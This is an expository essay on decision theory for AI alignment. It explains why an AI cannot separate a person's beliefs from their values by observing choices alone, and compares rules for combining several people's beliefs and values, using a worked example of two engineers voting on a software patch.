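An AI that distrusts what people say about their motives could not learn why Ben rejects a patch from his choices alone, however many it observed. A pessimistic Ben might put the chance of a fault at 0.5 and the loss at 18, while a fearful Ben might put them at 0.1 and 162. The two could face thousands of decisions and choose alike every time. Different pairs of beliefs and utilities can produce exactly the same choices, which economists call the identification problem.

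### Two Bens who always choose alike

Only the products of probability and utility affect which option a person prefers. For approving the patch, they are:

| | If the patch is sound | If it is faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Ben | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.5 × −18 = −9 | −4.5 |
| Fearful Ben | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.1 × −162 = −16.2 | −8.1 |

Each product in the second row is 1.8 times the one above it, and so is the total. This scaling does not change which option comes out ahead, so both Bens reject.

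They also agree about every other option, provided that every outcome of a faulty patch matters nine times as much to the fearful Ben as to the pessimistic Ben. Suppose the AI proposes releasing the patch to a few users first, which the pessimistic Ben values at 8 if the patch is sound and −6 if it is faulty. The proposal is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 to him. The fearful Ben values the faulty case at −54, so the proposal is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 54 = 1.8 to him, and both accept it.

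In general, suppose an option is worth *u* to the pessimistic Ben if the patch is sound and *v* if it is faulty. The fearful Ben values the same results at *u* and 9*v*, so his expected utility is

0.9*u* + 0.1 × 9*v* = 0.9*u* + 0.9*v* = 1.8 × (0.5*u* + 0.5*v*)

The last bracket is the pessimistic Ben's expected utility. One man's expected utility is always 1.8 times the other's, so they rank all options in the same order.

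Baccelli (2019) gives the general method in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Any new set of probabilities that rules out none of the states can replace the old one if the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. The products of probability and utility stay the same, and so do the choices. A third Ben could be 90 percent sure of a fault but value everything in that case at a ninth of what the pessimistic Ben does, so his loss from a fault would be only 2. His choices would therefore also be indistinguishable from those of the other two.

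An AI that only has to predict Ben's votes can use any of these descriptions. It needs the right one to use his belief for something else, such as advising Ann. The pessimistic Ben's belief of 0.5 might reflect experience that she lacks, but the fearful Ben agrees with her about the patch, so he has nothing to teach her about it.

### The surgeon's wife

This seems to contradict Savage, whose theory derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. The derivation assumes state-independent utility, meaning that a prize is worth the same to a person whichever state is true. The fearful Ben's utility is state-dependent, because the same prize matters more to him when the patch is faulty.

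Aumann raised the difficulty in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops the letter's example. Suppose Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. Money might mean less to him if she died, so his bets might not show how likely he thinks she is to survive.

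Some changes of this kind would show up in his bets. Suppose he thinks she is as likely to die as to live, and her death would make him more cautious, so that the utility of a sum of money would be its square root instead of the sum itself. He can bet on her death or on some event that has a 10 percent chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. This reversal violates one of Savage's postulates, which requires that the size of the prize never affect which event a person would rather bet on.

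But if her death would halve the value to him of every sum, his bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates. He still thinks her chances are even, but because he values winnings twice as much if she lives, Savage's method gives her survival a probability of two thirds. A patient who relied on that figure would be too optimistic about the operation.

Savage suggested describing the prizes more fully, so that fifty dollars with a living wife and fifty dollars with a dead one count as different prizes, each with its own utility. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require Mr. Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him fifty dollars and a living wife even if the operation kills her. The redescription would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that how much money is worth to people depends on their health.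 Savage knew the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### A convention about prizes

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Aumann developed a theory that adds lotteries with known odds and requires people to rank them the same way in every state. Both Bens can satisfy this requirement, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by nine does not change how a person ranks lotteries in that state. To get a unique probability, the theory must still assume that the utilities are equally large in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that state-independence makes the theory much less general. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a convention because the axioms do not imply it and no choice could confirm it.

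Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention can be arbitrary. In a version of their example, a euro will be worth one dollar if the central bank raises interest rates and two dollars if it does not. A trader considers a ticket that pays a dollar if rates rise as good as one that pays a dollar if they don't. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to the trader in both cases infers that a rise has a probability of one half. But the trader considers a ticket that pays a euro if rates don't rise twice as good as one that pays a euro if they do. An analyst who assumes that a euro is equally valuable to the trader in both cases therefore infers that a rise has a probability of one third. Both analysts follow Savage's method, and nothing in the trader's choices shows which currency, if either, has a constant value to the trader.

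Other assumptions would also let the AI separate Ben's beliefs from his values. Both Bens' choices imply that probability times loss is twice as large for a fault as for a sound patch. If the AI assumes that Ben shares Ann's prior and has the same evidence, his chance of a fault is 0.1 and his loss must be 162. If it assumes instead that he shares her utilities, his loss is 18 and his chance of a fault must be 0.5. An AI that adopted either assumption without other evidence would have decided in advance whether the disagreement came from priors or values.

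### Why bets do not settle it

Suppose the AI offers Ben a ticket that pays 1 if the patch is faulty. The pessimistic Ben will buy it at any price below 0.5. If money were worth the same to the fearful Ben in both states, he would pay no more than 0.1, and the ticket would tell the two apart. But perhaps he needs money nine times as much if the patch fails. Then he is willing to pay up to 0.5 as well, because at that price he weighs a gain of 0.5 by 0.1 × 9 and a loss of 0.5 by 0.9, and these weights are equal. In general,

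odds implied by the highest price = odds he believes × value of money if faulty ÷ value of money if sound

The price reveals the belief only if the last ratio is 1 or the AI knows what it is.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives an example. A man is paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. She is just willing to pay 10,000 dollars for insurance that pays 100,000 if he does not recover. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would infer that she thinks he has a 90 percent chance. But the same choice fits her actual belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well. That ratio is surely too large to be typical, but a smaller one would still mislead the observer. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), the man's employer wants to know her belief as a guide to whether he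 will recover.

Hidden financial interests can distort bets in the same way. Suppose Ben would have 900 dollars if the patch worked but only 100 if it failed, because he would lose a bonus. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person has. On that assumption, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to Ben if the patch fails. As a hedge, he would therefore buy a small ticket that pays if the patch fails, at nearly the same price as the pessimistic Ben. The AI could correct for this if it knew his finances, but not if failure made money matter more to him regardless of how much he had.

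The probabilities implied by small bets help predict how people invest. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, define them by scaling utility so that, at the person's current wealth, an extra dollar counts equally in every state. They prove that anyone who dislikes risk will put some money into a risky asset if and only if its average return under these probabilities is higher than a safe asset's. On this definition, the probability of a fault is 0.5 for both Bens if money matters nine times as much to the fearful one when the patch fails. Karni and Schmeidler stress that this probability need not be what a person believes, and it can change when the person's wealth does.

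### Watching Ben learn and work

Evidence does not separate the two Bens, even though they start from such different probabilities. Suppose a scanner finds nothing wrong with the patch. The pessimistic Ben starts at even odds of a fault and approves once the odds fall below 1 to 2. The fearful Ben starts at 1 to 9 and approves once they fall below 1 to 18. Each needs a result that is more than twice as likely for a sound patch as for a faulty one, so they change their votes together. Karni and Schmeidler point out that whenever two descriptions of a person fit the same choices, updating both by Bayes' rule gives different posteriors but the same choices afterwards.

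Jay Lu developed a method that uses reactions to information, but it needs many decisions in similar cases, each with its own independent signal. As Tsakas explains, the method uses how often a person makes each choice to estimate how often they expect each signal to occur. An AI could try this if Ben had reviewed thousands of similar patches and his expectations about scanner results matched how often those results occurred. It could not use the method for a single unusual patch.

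Ben's choices are more informative when he can affect whether there is a fault. Suppose the team has already decided to install the patch, and an hour of checking lowers the chance of a fault by five percentage points. The hour is worth 0.05 × (9 + 18) = 1.35 to the pessimistic Ben and 0.05 × (9 + 162) = 8.55 to the fearful one. After the second figure is divided by 1.8 to put both on the same scale, the fearful Ben still values the hour about three and a half times as much, so he should be willing to give up more for it. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey by Dreze and Rustichini (2000), treats this as a separate class of problem, in which people's influence over events can help identify their beliefs. But the AI has to know how much Ben thinks an hour of checking helps, which is another of his beliefs.

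Mr. Smith cannot affect his wife's operation, and Ben cannot change the code while he votes on it. Baccelli argues that a complete solution for such cases has to use preferences that go beyond choices. In a later paper, Baccelli adds that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify the beliefs of some people who do not maximize expected utility. This result does not help with the two Bens, because they do maximize expected utility.

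### Asking for the probability

The AI could ask Ben how likely the patch is to be faulty. It would then have to assume that he answers honestly and that the number he gives is the one he acts on. Economists often try to get honest answers by paying for accuracy. The usual method is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. If Ben reports *r*, his error is 1 − *r* when the patch is faulty and *r* when it is sound.

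For someone who wants to maximize average winnings and values money equally in both states, the best report is what they believe. But if the fearful Ben needs money nine times as much when the patch fails, he chooses *r* to minimize

0.1 × 9 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × *r*²

The two weights are equal, so his best report is 0.5, though he believes 0.1. Tsakas shows that the same distortion affects nearly all the standard ways of paying people for their beliefs, because each amounts to offering a menu of bets. Economists correct for dislike of risk by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, but this does not remove the distortion. An unpaid question avoids it but gives Ben less reason to think carefully. It also gives him less reason to be candid if he would rather sound worried about the patch than about his own workload.

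### Betting on something else

Tsakas proposes keeping the bets but placing them on a proxy, a second event that the person has no stake in once the first is settled. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial. His wife knows he had an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. She can bet on whether he got the drug, with the bet cancelled unless he recovers. If the bet stands, he has recovered, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had. The value of money therefore multiplies both sides of the bet equally and cancels out. A second bet, cancelled unless he stays paralysed, works the same way.

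Say her bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 80 percent if he recovered and 40 percent if he did not. These have to average out to the trial's 50 percent. If *r* is her overall probability that he recovers, then

0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5

so *r* is 0.25, and her beliefs about every combination follow:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| He got the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
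| He got the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he got the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10 percent. Since a placebo should make no difference, this is also what she believed before the trial.

An AI could build a proxy for Ben by collecting several scanners' verdicts on the patch, mixing in fake ones and drawing one at random. Suppose it draws a "faulty" verdict and tells him that half of the "faulty" verdicts in the mix are fake. Suppose also that both Bens think a real scanner is six times as likely to give this verdict on a faulty patch as on a sound one. The fearful Ben then puts the chance that the verdict is real at 80 percent if the patch proves faulty and 40 percent if it proves sound, while the pessimistic Ben puts it at about 63 and 22 percent. Before the draw, the two would have paid the same for a ticket on the fault itself, but bets on whether the verdict is real,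 given the patch's condition, distinguish them.

The method replaces the assumption that Ben has no stake in the patch with three others. Once he knows whether the patch was faulty, he must not care whether the verdict was real. He must also believe the AI's figure for the share of fakes and regard a fake verdict as no evidence at all. Ordinary choices cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Tsakas compares the proxy to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace an implausible assumption with ones that are easier to defend. But the first of the three could still fail if Ben expected more blame for ignoring a real warning than a fake one. Small errors also matter. If the wife had said 45 percent instead of 40, the inferred chance of recovery would have been below 6 percent instead of 10.

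### At what chance of a fault would you approve?

The AI can also ask about values directly, with the question that gave Ann's loss of 18: how likely would a fault have to be for approving and rejecting to be equally good? At Ben's threshold *t*, approval is worth exactly 0 to him:

(1 − *t*) × 9 = *t* × loss, so *t* = 9 ÷ (9 + loss)

The pessimistic Ben answers 9 ÷ 27, or one in three, and the fearful Ben answers 9 ÷ 171, or one in nineteen. Ben's own estimate does not appear in the formula because the question replaces it with *t*, so his answer depends only on his values.

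Once the AI knows his loss, it can work out his belief from his choices. Suppose they show that he is exactly undecided about installing the patch with a safeguard that halves the harm from a fault. If his threshold is one in three, the safeguard cuts the loss from 18 to 9, so he must think a fault is as likely as not. If his threshold is one in nineteen, the safeguard cuts the loss from 162 to 81, so he must put the chance of a fault at 0.1, since 0.9 × 9 = 0.1 × 81.

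Ben's threshold is a hypothetical preference rather than a choice, because he cannot decide how likely a fault is. When he votes, he acts on the chance he believes in. To state his threshold, he has to imagine believing in a different chance and report what he would do. Baccelli calls this a counterfactual choice and distinguishes it from an impossible one. For example, Mr. Smith says he would rather have a hundred dollars and a living wife than nothing and a dead one, but he could never face that decision because each option requires a different outcome of his wife's operation.

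*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which builds on an earlier theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, combines people's preferences over ordinary options with preferences of this more demanding kind. If the two sets agree within each state, they yield a single set of probabilities, except for states in which the person doesn't care what they receive. Baccelli cites a proof that counterfactual choices at one imagined probability are not enough for this. To rely on Ben's threshold, the AI has to assume that he would value the outcomes the same way whatever chance he imagined.

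The AI could try to turn the question into a real choice by offering Ben a patch drawn at random from a batch in which one in ten is known to be faulty. The pessimistic Ben should approve it and the fearful Ben reject it. But a Ben who thinks such figures usually understate the fault rate might also reject it, even with a loss of 18, so the test works only if he believes the figure.

The AI can partly check Ben's answers by asking for both his threshold and his probability. If Ben says he would approve a patch when the chance of a fault is below one in three, and that the chance for this patch is 0.1, he should have approved it. Since he rejected it, one of the answers is wrong or he had some other reason. A threshold of one in nineteen and a probability of 0.1 would fit his vote, but so would a threshold of one in three and a probability of 0.5, so the AI still depends on Ben to report the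 right pair.

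## Combining people who differ in both beliefs and values

Suppose Ann and Ben each want to approve a patch, and each honestly tells the AI how likely they think a fault is and how bad they think it would be. As before, a sound patch is worth 9 to each of them and rejection is worth 0.

| | Chance of a fault | Loss from a fault | Approval is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | 72 | +0.9 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
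| Average | 0.3 | 40 | −5.7 |

Ann approves the patch because she thinks a fault is unlikely, and Ben approves it because he wouldn't mind a fault much. If the AI averages their probabilities and their losses, it rejects the patch even though both of them want it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, recall that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed such cases among panels of experts in 1968 and thought the averages gave the right answer.

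In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticize a common view that an AI with several principals should satisfy their aggregate preferences. A preference for approving this patch mixes a belief with a value, so the AI has to decide whether to combine the preferences themselves or the beliefs and values behind them.

### Why Harsanyi's theorem needs shared beliefs

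Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns options whose probabilities everyone accepts. Suppose that Ann, Ben and the AI acting for them all maximize expected utility, and that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever Ann and Ben both are. Then there are fixed weights *a* and *b* such that, apart from a constant that never affects a choice,

AI's utility = *a* × Ann's utility + *b* × Ben's utility

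If the AI also follows Ann and Ben whenever they agree on which option is better, neither weight is negative.

To see why, we can plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for Ann and for Ben. If two options share a point, both people are indifferent between them, so the AI must value them equally. Its valuation therefore depends only on the point. If a fair coin chooses between two options, the point for the coin toss lies halfway between their points. Because the AI maximizes expected utility, its value for the toss also lies halfway between its values for the two options. The same reasoning works for a coin with any bias. A valuation that behaves like this along every line must be a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant.

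The step with the coin requires all three to agree on its chances. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, plan B is worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ann, and the AI considers following A if the patch is sound and B if it is faulty. If Ann and Ben agree on the probability that the patch is sound, their expected utilities add up to 10, so this mixture lies on the line between the two plans. But if Ann puts the chance of a sound patch at 0.9 and Ben puts the chance of a faulty one at 0.5, their expected utilities are 9 and 5, which add up to 14. That point is off the line, so the proof fails.

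The AI could accept this and maximize the sum of what Ann and Ben each expect to get, given their own beliefs. It would then respect every unanimous preference, but it would sometimes choose an option that gives a lower total however things turn out. If the mixture paid 8 instead of 10, Ann and Ben would expect 7.2 and 4, a total of 11.2, so the AI would prefer it to plan A. But the mixture would deliver a total of 8 and plan A a total of 10, whether the patch is sound or faulty.

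Harsanyi's weighted sum therefore suits a dispute purely about values. If an AI mistook Ben's pessimism for a large loss and added that loss to the sum, it would be treating his forecast as part of what he had at stake.

### Why the group ends up following one person

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that the theorem fails when people disagree about probabilities. If Ann and Ben differ in both beliefs and values, an AI that maximizes expected utility and obeys the Pareto principle must adopt the beliefs and values of one of them. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives two exceptions to Mongin's result, when everyone has the same beliefs and when everyone has the same utilities.

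We can adapt a short general proof from *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) to Ann, Ben and a single patch. The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the group must too. It also assumes that each person cares about some outcomes that don't matter to the other.

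Some options have odds that everyone accepts, such as letting a die choose between two plans. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these options, so the AI's utility is *a* times Ann's plus *b* times Ben's, and at least one of the weights is positive.

Now suppose Ann can stake part of her own bonus on the patch, which would bring her 1 if it is sound and cost her 4 if it is faulty. Ben doesn't care either way. Ann puts the chance of a fault at 0.1, so she expects

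0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5

and wants to go ahead. The Pareto principle then requires the AI to rank the stake at least as high as no stake. But if the AI puts the chance of a fault at 0.3, it values the stake at

*a* × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4) = −0.5*a*

which violates the principle unless *a* is zero. Different stakes would catch out any other probability. So if *a* is positive, the AI's probability has to be exactly Ann's 0.1. By the same argument, if *b* is positive, it has to be exactly Ben's 0.5. It cannot be both, so one of the weights is zero, and the AI ignores that person's values and shares the other's beliefs.

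The size of the disagreement makes no difference. If Ben had said 0.11 instead of 0.5, the AI would still have to ignore one of them.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Gilboa and colleagues think that the fault lies with the Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back down. For each man, winning is worth 1, no duel is worth 0, and losing, which is fatal, is worth −5. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each expects

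0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = +0.10

and prefers to fight. By the Pareto principle, society should also prefer the duel. But the two men cannot both have an 85 percent chance of winning. Under any belief they might share, their expected utilities add up to −4, because one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. They agree only because their opposite wishes and their contradictory beliefs cancel out.

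Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement on an option that is based on beliefs that contradict each other. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2016) emphasizes that the criticism applies even if everyone is rational. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

People can also agree spuriously on how to make decisions. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group that will vote on an amendment. Some members want it and others don't, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the group agrees with it. Everyone therefore supports requiring a two-thirds majority, but at least one side is wrong about how the vote will turn out. A team that unanimously chose such a rule for approving an AI's proposals could be in the same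 position.

To recognize spurious unanimity, an AI has to know what people believe, and their choices alone do not reveal it. Suppose two other duellists consider their chances even, and to each of them winning is worth 1.7 and losing −1.5. Each expects

0.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.10

just as the first two did. Like the pessimistic and the fearful Ben, the two pairs could always choose alike. Yet the second pair's beliefs do not conflict, so their agreement is genuine, and an AI that weighed their utilities equally would endorse the duel.

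### Respecting agreement only where beliefs match

Gilboa and colleagues repair the principle by applying it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every result. They prove that a group obeys this restricted version exactly when its utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. Under further conditions, these combinations are weighted averages.

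The half about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The half about beliefs is more surprising, because the restricted principle applies only where nobody disagrees about probabilities. The proof begins with an event to which Ann and Ben both give a probability of one half. Each is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The AI must be indifferent too, so it gives the event the same probability. Gilboa and colleagues then mix events, much as Harsanyi's proof mixes options, to show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities. This step assumes that people can divide events as finely as they like.

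The theorem does not determine the weights, and the weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on values. If Ben has reviewed patches for ten years and Ann has to pay for any outage, the AI could give more weight to his probability and to her losses. It can do so only if it has separated each person's beliefs from their values.

Brandl adds conditions that determine the weights. Everyone's beliefs count equally, and the AI rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them up. The theorem covers groups of three or more, but we can try the rule on the case where Ann fears a loss of 18, Ben fears a loss of 162, and both put the chance of a fault at 0.1. Rejection scores 0.67 for Ann and 0.95 for Ben, about 1.61 in total. Approval scores 0.9 for each, or 1.8 in total, so the AI approves.

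This settles how to scale Ben's utilities, but the result depends on which outcomes the AI counts. Suppose a data breach is also possible and both people value it at −1,000. Their utilities now cover the same range, so the rule in effect adds up the original numbers. Approval is worth 6.3 to Ann and −8.1 to Ben, for a total of −1.8, so the AI rejects the patch, even if the patch could not cause a breach.

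### Looking for one belief that everyone could share

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a different test. It ranks one option above another if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is also a single belief under which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief.

Two trades with the same mathematics motivate the test. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap. In the second, two investors each have a dollar. One thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year, the other thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet their dollars on it. Mathematically, a dollar that pays out if oil is expensive and a dollar that pays out if it is cheap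 play the same roles as the two fruits. But an observer has no reason to talk anyone out of liking apples, whereas the investors cannot both be right about oil. The swap passes the test, but the bet fails because any belief that makes it attractive to one investor makes it unattractive to the other.

Differing beliefs don't disqualify a deal if it would make sense without the difference. In a third example, an inventor thinks that a new company has a 90 percent chance of making 10 million dollars, but will not risk the 1 million it needs. A venture capitalist puts the chance at only 30 percent and offers the million in return for half the profit. The capitalist expects

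0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8

million dollars, and the inventor gets a chance of 5 million without risking anything. Any shared probability above one in six would make both of them want the deal, so it passes.

The patch in the opening example also passes the no-betting test. If Ann and Ben both put the chance of a fault at 0.1, approval would be worth 0.9 to her and 7.3 to him. The test therefore allows an agreement that averaging would overturn.

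To apply the test, an AI needs to know people's utilities and whether they are willing to take part, but not what they believe. It could ask each duellist what chance of victory would leave him undecided. The first two men would each say 83 percent. Their chances of winning have to add up to 100 percent, so no shared belief can satisfy both. The second two would each say 47 percent, and a shared belief in even odds satisfies both. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler see a practical advantage in this, because beliefs may be hard to observe and people could misreport them. The AI still has to separate people's values from their beliefs.

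The test is sensitive to the list of possibilities, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge. Suppose we add to the duel a remote chance that both pistols misfire and the men become lifelong friends, an outcome worth 10 to each. A belief that makes this outcome likely enough would give both men a reason to fight, so the duel now passes the test, even if neither man thinks the outcome possible. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this problem by considering only averages of the beliefs people actually hold, but then the AI has to know those beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend considering a wider range of beliefs by arguing that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so all of them might be.

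### What averaging probabilities leaves out

Averaging is a poor way to combine beliefs that rest on different evidence, and the restricted Pareto principle can go wrong for the same reason, even when people's probabilities match. Suppose a system has failed, and Ann and Ben both initially think there is a 45 percent chance that the network caused the failure, a 45 percent chance that the disk did, and a 10 percent chance that the database did. One repair fixes both network and disk faults, and another fixes only database faults. Ann then privately learns that the disk is fine, and Ben privately learns that the network is fine. Each now thinks the first repair has a 45/55, or 82 percent, chance of working. They agree on every probability relevant to the choice and both prefer the first repair, so choosing it satisfies the restricted principle. It also passes the no-betting test and is the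 better choice when their probabilities are averaged. But their combined evidence rules out both the disk and the network, so only the second repair will work.

Mongin and Marcus Pivato called this complementary ignorance. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that anyone who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle could already see the problem. Ann's probability for a disk fault is zero and Ben's for a network fault is zero, so together they rule out both faults. This reasoning holds if the zeros come from evidence, but if Ben has never taken network faults seriously, the AI can't learn anything about the network from his zero.

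Ordinary averaging, or linear pooling, also fits badly with Bayes' rule. An alternative is geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities for each possibility, takes a root, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two people, two possibilities and equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds. Ann's odds of a fault are 1 to 9 and Ben's are even, so the pooled odds are 1 to 3. That gives a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.3 under linear pooling.

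Now suppose everyone sees a test result that they consider nine times as likely if the patch is faulty as if it is sound. Ann's probability that it is faulty rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and Ben's from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben would each lose only 3 from a fault, approval would make sense at any probability of a fault below 0.75. An AI using linear pooling would therefore reject the patch if it pooled before the test and approve it if it pooled afterwards, on the same evidence. Geometric pooling removes this dependence on order. Pivato and Tchouante report that the economist Franz Dietrich obtained geometric pooling from a result much like that of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler.

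Geometric pooling also gets the failed system right, because it rules out any cause to which someone assigns zero probability. For the same reason, it lets anyone veto a possibility without evidence. Its answer can also depend on how finely the AI divides the possibilities. Suppose Ann's 0.1 chance of a fault consists of 0.09 for a minor fault and 0.01 for a serious one, while Ben's 0.5 consists of 0.05 for minor and 0.45 for serious. The pooled chance of a fault is 0.25 if the AI uses the categories "sound" and "faulty", but about 0.17 if it uses "sound", "minor" and "serious". Linear pooling gives 0.3 either way.

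Like averaging, geometric pooling also fails to add up independent evidence. So before choosing a rule, the AI has to identify which part of the disagreement is about beliefs, and estimate how much of that part comes from different information and how much from different priors.

Pivato and Tchouante argue that combining beliefs is a problem about knowledge while combining values is an ethical one, and that there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both. To isolate the ethical problem, they use events about which people with very different beliefs almost agree. For example, Ann and Ben may disagree about how long a build will take, but each will think the chance that its length in microseconds is an even number is very close to one half. Pivato and Tchouante require the group to respect unanimity only about choices that depend on such events, in the limit as the remaining disagreement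 vanishes. They prove that this requirement makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities without constraining the group's probabilities. An AI that followed this approach could estimate the chance of a fault from the evidence, which seems better than using a formula that takes no account of whether a belief is based on a test result or a hunch.

### Whether an AI may overrule people who agree

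If Ann and Ben both want a patch and the AI rejects it because of an average, they can reasonably call the AI paternalistic. They understand their own situation, neither has made a logical error, and the patch affects nobody else.

This complaint is hard to answer when a choice affects only one person. Nakamura isolates a principle called Liberalism, which requires the group to follow a person's preference between options that matter only to them, such as the colour of their shirt. Combined with respect for unanimity about certain outcomes, this principle brings back the impossibility. The proof with Ann's bonus relied on such a choice. Ben did not care what she did with her money, so no opposing wishes and beliefs cancelled out, and the AI cannot dismiss the case as spurious unanimity. If it averages their beliefs and gives her values any weight, it has to oppose her staking her bonus on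 her own judgement.

The no-betting test lets Ann go ahead because everyone affected gains under her own belief. But it ranks options only when the people affected already agree on them, so it can't settle whether to approve a patch that Ann wants to approve and Ben wants to reject. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest using averaging and the no-betting test for different purposes. A country has to decide as a group whether to use nuclear power, so it needs the complete ranking of options that averaging provides. The weaker no-betting test is more suitable for trade, since people can decide for themselves whether to take part. An AI could likewise average when it must make one decision for everybody, and let Ann decide what to do with her own bonus.

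That leaves the patch from the opening example, which affects both people and which both want. An AI that averages would reject it, largely because Ben's forecast is so bad for Ann. If the chance of a fault were 0.5, approval would be worth 4.5 − 36 = −31.5 to her. If his forecast rests on evidence she has not seen, the AI can show it to her, and she will probably change her vote without being overruled. If it reflects only his prior, she has already considered the risk using her own beliefs, and the AI would be rejecting the patch for her sake because of a belief she does not hold. I think the complaint of paternalism is justified in that case.

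No shared belief could justify the duellists' agreement, unlike Ann and Ben's. If the duellists had a common prior, they would call off the duel once it was common knowledge that both were willing to fight, just as traders would call off a bet. If their priors differ, they could listen to each other's reasons and still agree to fight.

### People who hold a range of probabilities

The impossibility may arise only because the theory requires exact probabilities. Ann might say only that the chance of a fault is between 0.05 and 0.2. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, she would judge one option at least as good as another only if it were at least as good under every probability in that range. Otherwise, she would withhold judgement.

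This helps a little. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) summarizes a 2016 theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues, which shows that a group can obey the Pareto principle and give everyone's values some weight as long as their probability ranges overlap. The group's own range must lie inside the overlap. If Ben's range runs from 0.15 to 0.5, the AI can use probabilities between 0.15 and 0.2. If his range starts at 0.3, the AI has to ignore one of the two people.

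Overlap is not enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. Nakamura proves that the group must then ignore somebody unless everyone considers the same probability most plausible. If Ann and Ben both take every probability from 0.05 to 0.5 seriously, but Ann finds 0.1 the single most plausible and Ben finds 0.11 the single most plausible, the group must still ignore somebody.

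Kurata and Nakamura found a further problem when they asked how a group should treat people who withhold judgement. They considered a mirror image of the Pareto principle: if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, the group should not do so either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform brings the first politician 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another, and the second politician the reverse. Both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state. At 0.8, the first politician expects

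0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = +10

from the reform, and so will not call the status quo at least as good. The second politician reaches the same position by relying on 0.2. The mirror rule therefore forbids the group to call the status quo at least as good. But the reform costs the two of them a total of 40 in either state, so a group that weighs them equally has to prefer the status quo.

The politicians have identical beliefs, but their agreement is spurious because they rely on opposite ends of the same range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group obeying the mirror rule must adopt one person's values, unless everyone whose values it counts holds the same exact probability rather than a range.

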